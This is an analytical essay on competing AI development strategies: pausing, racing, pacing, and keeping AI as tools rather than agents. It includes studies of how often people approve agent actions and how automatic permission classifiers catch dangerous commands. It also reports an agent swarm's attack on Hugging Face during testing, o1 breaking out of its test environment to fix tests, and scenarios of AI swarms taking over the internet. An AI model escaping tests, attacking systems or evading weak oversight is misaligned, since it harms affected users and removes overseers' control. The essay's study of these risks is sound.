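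This argument has some merit. No small model would have organised the attack on Hugging Face, and researchers learned a lot from that attack. But much useful safety work doesn't need such powerful models. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, tested data filtering on models with only 6.9 billion parameters. And if today's models really do offer almost endless material for research, researchers could study them for ten years without training stronger ones. Amodei suggests that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His case against taking much longer has to rest on the lives lost through delay and the threat from rivals, not on the argument about learning.

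Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

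Amodei's argument depends on the premise that careful companies can make the risks "very small" in the time they have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, the race to the top leads rivals to copy both Anthropic's speed and its inadequate precautions.

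### From racing to pacing

Amodei no longer defends going as fast as possible. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

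He therefore proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. In November he also outlined legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

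This brings Anthropic close to staged development, though without an agreed ceiling at which work must stop. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Pachocki had already asked companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when the person proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this objection, but Congress would have to pass it.

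Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning from Anthropic because he believed both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, and the share sale raised over $81 billion.

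The signatories want very different things. They include Soares, who wants a halt, Aguirre and Miotti, who favour intermediate paths, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, one of the organisers, acknowledges that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The statement is therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but it gives little support to any particular alternative.

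The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, since in February the company dropped its promise to pause. It is less fair to say that Anthropic did this "quietly", because the company explained its reasons in public. Amodei's November essay defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He concedes "many mistakes" but writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

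The record partly supports both sides. Other companies copied Anthropic's safety framework, as one would expect in a race to the top. But Anthropic then abandoned the framework's most demanding promise, partly because competitors had made no such promise.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise, shared by MIRI and the companies, that a sufficiently capable AI will transform the world quickly and more or less by itself. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

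In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from people's decisions to use those products and change how they work. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest effects on society to take decades. In the meantime, people and organisations would stay in charge, and more and more jobs would consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

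Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to remain a tool, as Aguirre does, but they don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In their view, many limits on AI's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If an AI suggests a brilliant new drug, for example, the drug still has to go through clinical trials. Their view depends on these outside limits holding even against very capable AI.

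It also explains why they prefer building resilience over restricting development. By resilience they mean institutions' ability to respond quickly to harms that nobody predicted. ARIA's effort to make widely used software harder to attack is one example. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal, since the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. For instance, a licence that only a few giant companies could obtain might increase those companies' power.

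The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view because it happened during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a way to reach other companies' computers is a kind of deployment, and that better outside defences would have stopped the attack. That reply seems reasonable, but it means ordinary controls have to start inside the laboratory, much earlier than product safety rules usually do.

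Their position has shifted as AI has improved. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a keynote the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This exception is significant because Amodei believes such improvement has begun. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", and he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

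In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They still think institutions will limit how fast society changes, but they also want to reform them. In medicine, for example, they would look for ways to speed up drug testing.

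They also doubt that AI can do AI research without much human help. Agents have made rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but when Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This agrees with METR's and Epoch AI's findings about judgment. The rejections are weaker evidence that AI will remain unable to do such research, because METR's staff rated newer models clearly higher than those of a year earlier. AI can also speed up research without being able to write a good paper unaided, and it already appears to have done so at Anthropic.

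### Where the views divide

Most of the disagreement between these views and the intermediate proposals comes down to four questions.

| Question | Those who would halt | Those who would build AGI | Those who see AI as normal technology | Those who favour an intermediate path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do tools stay tools? | Not as AI approaches superhuman ability | They needn't, if developers train and monitor agents carefully | Yes, if organisations control how people use them | Some think so, given the right design; others plan for agents and rely on bounds or stops |
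| How much of the benefit needs general, autonomous AI? | Some does, but it isn't worth the risk yet | A great deal, including faster cures | Less than companies expect, because institutions limit the pace | Tool advocates think surprisingly little; others would still build general AI |
| Can anyone define and enforce the limits? | Yes, if the United States and China lead a global agreement soon | A halt is infeasible, but evaluators and speed limits could work | Drastic limits are unnecessary, and capable models will spread anyway | Yes, though they disagree about whether to rely on design, law or a treaty |
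| Which risks matter most, and which would each path raise? | Loss of control, because people can't recover from it | Loss of control and misuse, but also lost cures and authoritarian states taking the lead | Familiar harms such as inequality, which drastic limits could make worse | Mainly loss of control, at the price of some delayed benefits |

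## Do tools stay tools?

The most common objection to tool AI is that it won't last, because people will turn the tools into agents. Gwern Branwen made the fullest case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argues that users and developers keep finding reasons to let a system act for itself, because agents are worth more to the people who use them and because agents become more intelligent than tools. Either reason could hold without the other. For example, a company might replace a tool with an agent that is no more intelligent, just to save the wages of the person who operated it.

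### Why an agent might be worth more

People often want results more than advice. In Branwen's examples, a driver wants to reach a destination more than to get directions, and an investor can do little with an excellent tip about a share price that will last only a few microseconds. Waiting for a person to approve each step also slows the whole system, and wastes more of the AI's speed as the AI gets faster.

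After a while, the person using a tool may even make the results worse. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", where each player is a person with a computer. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and chose among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly lost through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

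Branwen accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The economic argument is about the general trend, so a few fields that don't adopt agents don't refute it.

### Why an agent might become more intelligent

A system that can choose its data can learn from far less of it. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it receives results for random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to get within a degree or so. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 degrees, then try 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to about one degree.

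Branwen finds similar advantages throughout AI. A network can choose which part of an image to examine and how long to work on a hard question. During training, a program can choose the next examples, the learning rate and the network's design. A system that acts can also reach situations missing from existing records. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

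Branwen counts all of these choices as agency, but supporters of tool AI have no reason to forbid a network from deciding where to look in a photograph. Developers could use nearly everything on Branwen's list and still sell a product that only answers questions. They would lose the chance to let the system learn from its own actions in the world, though Bengio would have people run some of those experiments instead. So the argument shows that good AI has to make many choices, but not that it needs much autonomy.

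The history of language models partly supports Branwen. The models acquired their broad knowledge by predicting fixed text, which involves no action. Reinforcement learning then drove their gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR found that models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning seems to help most where feedback is quick and reliable. A company can also train a model with reinforcement learning and then release it without tools such as web browsing, as OpenAI did at first with o1-preview.

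AI's growing role in AI research is a closer test, since much of research is choosing experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, probably mostly because of AI, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That is roughly what Branwen would predict. However, METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also compares research done with today's agents to research done with weaker AI, so it doesn't show how much an equally advanced tool would have helped.

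### Three routes from tool to agent

A tool can become an agent when a user puts it in a loop, when its developer trains it to act, or when training gives it goals nobody asked for.

AutoGPT is the standard example of a loop. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a stranger way for a tool to become an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more effective than all the others, so the best plan may be to run the AI as an agent. The tool could recommend this just by answering the question well, without having a goal of its own.

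Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that developers train models to act because it makes business sense. It also argues that developers can't reliably prevent a model from developing goals of its own, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Nobody had asked o1 to do that, but it was still doing its assigned task, so the incident is weak evidence that it had a goal of its own.

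Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goals that designers never specified. Branwen thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be very good at imitating agents.

| How a tool becomes an agent | Safeguards that address it | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user puts it in a loop | Control over who can download or program the model; liability; Aguirre's rule for systems that someone could "easily" make autonomous | Anyone who has the weights can write the loop |
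| Its developer trains it to act | Licences and liability; Drexler's bounded tasks; MONA, which limits what the agent learns to plan | A rival outside the rules can train an unrestricted agent |
| Goals arise unasked in training | Bengio's rules for data and training; monitoring | Nobody has shown that the rules work in a large model, and monitoring is getting harder |

Neither filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model nor capping its capabilities blocks any of these routes, though filtering limits what the resulting agent could do. Bengio's design does the most to prevent goals nobody asked for, but almost nothing to stop a user from building a loop. Aguirre's passive general assistant depends on loops being hard to build, but building them has become very easy.

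### From chat windows to agents, 2023 to 2026

The years since 2023 have been a natural experiment in whether tools stay tools. At first, most people used language models by typing into a chat window and reading the reply. Companies could have kept improving that product, and in most fields no law pushed them either way. By 2026, the leading companies were all selling agents. This shows what companies and customers chose when both options were available, though the experiment isn't clean because the models also became cheaper and much more capable during those years.

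GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes on METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra's best guess had been 24 hours by the end of the year. By November, the best models could finish tasks about a working week long.

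Part of the early rise in AI time horizons took less improvement than it appears to. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. The later growth, from hours to days, is outside the range where difficulty is nearly flat.

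The way people use AI has changed along with its abilities. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) wrote that most use had been conversation a year earlier, but that sessions now increasingly consisted of long tasks for agents. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of projects with active coding agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

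One comparison in the June report separates the effect of the software around the model from the effect of the model itself. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in the chat window or in Cowork, a product for office work, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic rated the AI's autonomy on a five-point scale and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and still 0.26 points higher when both groups used Sonnet models. People with similar models and similar tasks delegated more when the product made it easy. Better model training can't close this route to greater autonomy, because the change is in the surrounding software.

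Anthropic has gone further than most of its customers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents its staff direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, cites the same study's finding that the agent in an interactive session spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Without that waiting, the session would take a fifth as long, which creates a strong incentive to remove the person.

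### What people approve and what they stop

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these approvals completely in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust agents probably quit long before their 750th session.

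Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand uninterrupted runs also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and trust mattered as well as the models' ability. Anthropic concluded that people were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle.

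Meanwhile, users' approvals had come to provide little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. The company then paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Using both would have raised this to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the classifier missed.

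The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was gathering evidence for a change that would make its product more convenient. But the 97% comes from real use, and people probably weren't weighing each of those requests. On 14 August, the automatic check replaced step-by-step approval as the default for individual and team subscribers.

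People did pay attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented before starting work. Across about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and that each prompt led to about ten actions. This gives people real control, and Aguirre might accept it if they kept the key decisions. But they don't control each step, as the usual definition of a tool requires.

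Oversight also declines on harder work. On the interface that other companies use to build their own products, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. The figure across all tasks was 73%, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Claude estimated these figures from single actions, without seeing the customer's whole system. Nearly all the figures on approval come from Anthropic, which sells the agents, and other companies' customers may behave differently.

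### Where a person still decides

Agents have not spread evenly across fields. In Anthropic's February data, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Coding involves many small actions, which inflates its share. Agents' autonomy also varied by task. Requests to retrieve patients' medical records scored 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, while cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7, though some of those trades may have been simulations.

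Aviation is the best counterexample to the economic argument. Branwen noted that human error causes most airline accidents and doubted whether pilots still made flying safer. A decade later, regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets, although autopilots do most of the flying. Pilots are expensive, so the pressure Branwen described exists. But every airline faces the same rule, so none loses business by obeying it.

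Medicine is similar but has more exceptions. A doctor usually has to sign a prescription and may have to answer for it in court. In 2018, however, American regulators approved a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. It does one thing, and its makers could measure how often it was wrong.

Finance and weapons fit Branwen's account better. Trading programs have long bought and sold without anyone approving each order. In 2012 one of them cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the industry continued to automate. Trading rules rely on automatic limits, much like the classifier in Claude Code. Branwen also describes how the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and how by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. The Pentagon's 2012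 directive on such weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and rivals at war have no shared regulator to set limits for them.

So law can keep a person in charge for decades when it binds all competitors and mistakes are visible and expensive, but much office work meets neither condition.

Some products have stayed advisory without any law requiring it. AlphaFold still only predicts a protein's structure, because that is what biologists want from it. Explanations were the most common product of Claude conversations in the June report, at 17%, and guidance was another 11%. Someone who wants to understand a diagnosis or choose a career isn't looking for an agent to do it for them. Branwen's claim that people want results is too sweeping for these uses, but they exist alongside agents and don't hold them back.

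In most fields, poor performance has done more than law to keep AI systems as tools. AutoGPT attracted enormous interest in 2023 and then disappointed its users. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026) quoted Anthropic economist Peter McCrory as saying that Claude struggled most on the most complex tasks, which made human direction more valuable there. That gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but the reason weakens as models improve. Accidents have had only a brief effect. OpenAI paused training for only two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic gave its largest customers a few extra months before changing their default. Neither company went back to selling systems that only give advice.

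### Putting the agency in separate code

Bengio and Drexler don't deny that people will want agents. Drexler says of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated" (quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*). Both propose to keep the agency outside the model, where people can inspect it. Bengio would put it in ordinary code that consults a predictor, and Drexler would put it in the connections between bounded services.

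Keeping a system's goals in a written program is a good answer to the worry about safety, because an engineer can read and delete them there. Nobody can do that with a goal encoded in a trillion weights. If the predictor really has no goals, the written ones are the only goals the system has.

It also answers the half of the competitive argument that concerns speed. An agent with a separate automatic check can work almost as fast as one without, because it doesn't have to wait for a person. Claude Code's classifier is the best evidence that such a check can survive in the market. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, and the check cost so little that the company stopped charging most subscribers for it. The adopters may have been more productive to begin with, but there is no sign that the check drove them away. On speed, Branwen's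 choice between a slow tool and a fast agent leaves out a third option, an agent supervised by a separate program.

Neither reply deals with the model that does the work. In Claude Code, only the check is separate, and the model doing the work is an ordinary one whose developer trained it to act. Bengio's rules would forbid rewarding a model for the results of its actions, yet reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. If an agent built under his rules is noticeably worse at those tasks, customers will buy a rival's, however easy its code is to inspect. Bengio expects a better grasp of causes to make up the difference, but LawZero has yet to show this.

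Drexler's version is also limited by the shortage of human attention. A plan that people can inspect protects them only if someone inspects it, and Anthropic's employees already produce more agent output than they have time to read. They have responded by building more software to watch the agents, which is sensible but replaces human inspection with another automatic check.

A rival could also copy the predictor and leave out the guardrail. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that this applies to every safe design, since anyone who knew how to build an aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. The risk is therefore a reason to want rules that bind competitors, but not to prefer another design.

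### What would settle the question

The economic argument would be weakened if experienced users, free to choose, went back to approving each step, or if companies that bought only advisory AI earned as much as competitors with agents. So far the trend has been in the opposite direction. Law could still keep AI a tool, much as aviation rules keep two pilots in the cockpit. To show this, supporters of tool AI need an example of a rule that keeps people making the decisions in a field where AI agents already work well and foreign competitors are free to use them. The two-pilot rule isn't such an example, because foreign airlines follow it too.

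Researchers could test the claim about intelligence by training two models with the same amount of computation, one only on fixed data and one that also learns by acting, and comparing them on research tasks that neither has practised. LawZero's planned comparisons between small models come close to this. The trend across model sizes would matter more than the result at any one size. Branwen expects the agent's advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder, so it would be strong evidence for Bengio if that advantage shrank as models grew. If it widened instead, safe predictors would fall further behind each year.

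To test whether a trained predictor has goals nobody asked for, researchers could ask it about something its answer can't change, such as the result of a finished experiment, and vary only what people will do with the answer. A predictor without such goals should give the same probability each time. If its answers consistently shifted towards those that led people to take a particular action, Bengio's main claim would be wrong. Unchanged answers would support the claim less strongly, since a capable system might recognise the test.

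Companies already collect figures that can test the reply about separate code. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission requests switched off. Now that a fast automatic check is the default, a fall in that share would mean that people were mainly avoiding the interruptions, while a continued rise would mean that they were avoiding the supervision. A fall would also mean that a supervised agent can compete with an unsupervised one.

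## How much of the benefit needs general, autonomous AI?

Even if laws could keep AI systems as tools, people would want to know what they were giving up. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre claims that tools can provide almost everything people want from AGI. This claim is easiest to test in science, where researchers have used specialised models, general models and swarms of agents, sometimes on the same problems.

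### Proteins and storms

AlphaFold is the best case for narrow AI. It doesn't select actions, and it models only molecules. Google DeepMind reports that the system has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and that more than three million people have used the free database. The work won a Nobel Prize (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaFold*).

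General models are still behind specialised ones in this field. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), found that specialised models were clearly better at predicting protein structures and aligning sequences, though the general models it covered, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested newer ones in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026). Given only a protein's sequence, the models did well above chance at tasks such as finding its known functional regions. But that is a low standard in a field with tools as strong as AlphaFold, and the researchers didn't compare the models with specialised tools.

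In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) taught a general language model to fold proteins, but the model does it by calling SimpleFold, a specialised structure predictor. The training also lowered the model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.4% to 70.3%, about 25 fewer correct answers. Liu and colleagues hope that reasoning in language will eventually improve the predicted structures, but they haven't tested this.

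Weather forecasting looks similar. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which the company equates to about a decade of progress in meteorology. One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute, so forecasters can now look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 last year. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, a set of 50 forecasts will miss that possibility about 60% of the time, even if the model's odds are exactly right, while a set of 1,000 will almost never miss it.

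Human forecasters still issue the warnings. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center warn Jamaica that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly. An AI that issued such warnings by itself might save some minutes, far less than the extra day the forecast provides.

Both fields had decades of reliable measurements to train on, and in both the model has a clearly defined output. Narrow AI seems to capture most of the benefit where such data and a clear output exist, but many problems have neither.

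### Mathematics

In mathematics, specialised systems were ahead for a while and then lost their lead. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which the best school students attempt six hard problems. In 2024 two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

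A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's general model had achieved a gold-medal result. According to Maginative, it scored 35 points within the time limit, working in ordinary language. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that an OpenAI model got the same score. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists a specialised system, Aristotle, that also reached gold standard in 2025, so that year's contest didn't settle whether general or specialised systems were better.

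The results from 2026 are clearer. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave general models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, a few simple tools and a budget of $50 per conjecture. The best model settled 30% of them. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate system that combines a general model with AlphaProof, had settled 9% of the same conjectures at a similar cost. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nexus, which used a model two or three months older than the best ones in the test.

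Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) removed that problem in *h1* by using the same model on both sides of the comparison. Their simple program keeps a general model working on a proof, shows it the errors that the proof checker Lean finds, and has it summarise what it learned before it tries again. On five open problems, it was more cost-effective than the full Nexus system. With a stronger model, it also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO. The program's design still mattered a great deal, because a clumsy connection to Lean made the same model much more expensive and less successful.

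So in mathematics, general models have made much of the specialised machinery unnecessary. This doesn't show that a mathematical AI needs to be able to write contracts. Someone might be able to train an equally good model that knows only mathematics, but there is little commercial reason to try when general models already exist.

### What the agents added in mathematics

The famous results of 2026 show more about autonomy. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

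OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once and finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. People picked the problem, assigned some groups of agents to prove that smooth solutions always exist and others to disprove it, and moved agents over from other problems after a smaller group solved a related one. They also used another AI system to collect each group's best ideas and passed these on to the other groups.

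These decisions were important but few. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about eight and a half per second, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need over 3,000 working years to read it all. Nobody could have done this work with a tool that needed approval at each step.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November depended much more on one person, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on it with Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the plan to combine two quite different ideas and guided Claude to the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), a sceptic about current AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that Claude could not have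 found the proof without months of such guidance.

Some evidence supports Marcus's view. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. The models also improved between August and November, though, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to Alpöge.

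Alpöge had also worked with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on a problem closely related to Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI recognises that they solved it first. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the two announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes itself in November. So a small team of experts working with AI reached a solution about ten weeks after OpenAI's swarm did. In this case, the main benefit of autonomy seems to have been speed, rather than a result that people and AI couldn't have reached together.

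People dispute how much the swarm depended on human work. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) raises the broader question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If scientists decide they can't, even very good tools will deliver less than Aguirre hopes.

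*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in their papers. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the six months to December; the previous record for a whole year was four. Binder estimates that solving Navier–Stokes cost about $2.7 million, while nine more ordinary problems cost an average of about $110 each. A human mathematician would need at least several months, and often years, to solve one of the ordinary problems. The cost estimates are rough because companies publish little about the computation they use.

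People may want to understand mathematics as well as know which statements are true. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". An autonomous AI can produce more than people have time to understand, and a passive model that explains the proof would then be the more useful product.

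### Searching for new enzymes

Agents can search biology's large databases much as they search for proofs, but a computer usually can't check what they find. If 1,000 agents each spent 20 hours searching DNA databases for new enzyme systems, that would be 20,000 hours of agent time, or about ten working years for one person.

Autonomy would make such a search faster and wider, though a human team with good tools might reach the same result more slowly. Generality would probably help more, since a fixed search program finds only what its author specified, while a general model can write new searches and judge whether an odd result is interesting. Finding out what a new enzyme system does would still take laboratory experiments, and adding more agents wouldn't shorten the time bacteria need to grow.

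### How much people slow things down

A simple calculation shows how much speed is lost by keeping people involved. Let h be the share of a project's time that people still have to spend, and suppose that tools make everything else s times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

If tools make 80% of the work instantaneous and people do the remaining 20% at their usual pace, the project runs five times faster. If tools make 95% of the work instantaneous, it runs 20 times faster. These are upper limits. Tools that are only ten times faster than people would speed up the project 3.6 times in the first case and 6.9 times in the second.

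How much time an autonomous system would save beyond what tools already save depends on what the remaining work is. Suppose tools eliminate 80 days of a 100-day project. If the other 20 days are all human thought, as they might be in mathematics, an AI that took over the thinking could finish almost at once. But if cells have to grow in a dish for 15 of those days, the AI could remove only the other five. The speed-up would rise from 5 times to 6.7 times, so people who kept making the decisions themselves would lose rather little.

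Software is close to the first case, since Anthropic's agents spend most of an interactive session waiting for a person. Medicine is closer to the second. A new drug might take four years in the laboratory and another eight in human trials and approval. Even if AI did all the laboratory work instantly, the total would fall only from twelve years to eight, and an AGI would also have to wait for the human trials.

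A general, autonomous AI could perhaps design shorter trials or persuade regulators to accept other evidence, but a researcher with good tools could also attempt both. The larger gain may come from choosing better drugs. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new medicines, though each would take just as long. Predicting which drugs will succeed is the kind of problem that narrow models have handled well, at least where there is enough data on past failures.

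The formula applies to a single project, but a society can also get more results by running more projects at once. If tools do 80% of the work, each scientist has time for five projects instead of one. Eventually the society runs out of scientists. An AGI that could be copied would remove that limit, but the supply of laboratories would still limit the number of projects unless the AGI could also build and operate them.

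Physical limits of this kind apply much more to materials, batteries, farming and most of engineering than to mathematics, software and the design of AI itself. AI design is therefore among the fields where autonomy adds the most, and it is also the field that people worried about losing control of AI most want to slow down.

### Research or ordinary work

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) disputes the assumption, made so far in this section, that the main benefits lie in science. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and about the same to public research, together only about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread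 of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. The country also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour.

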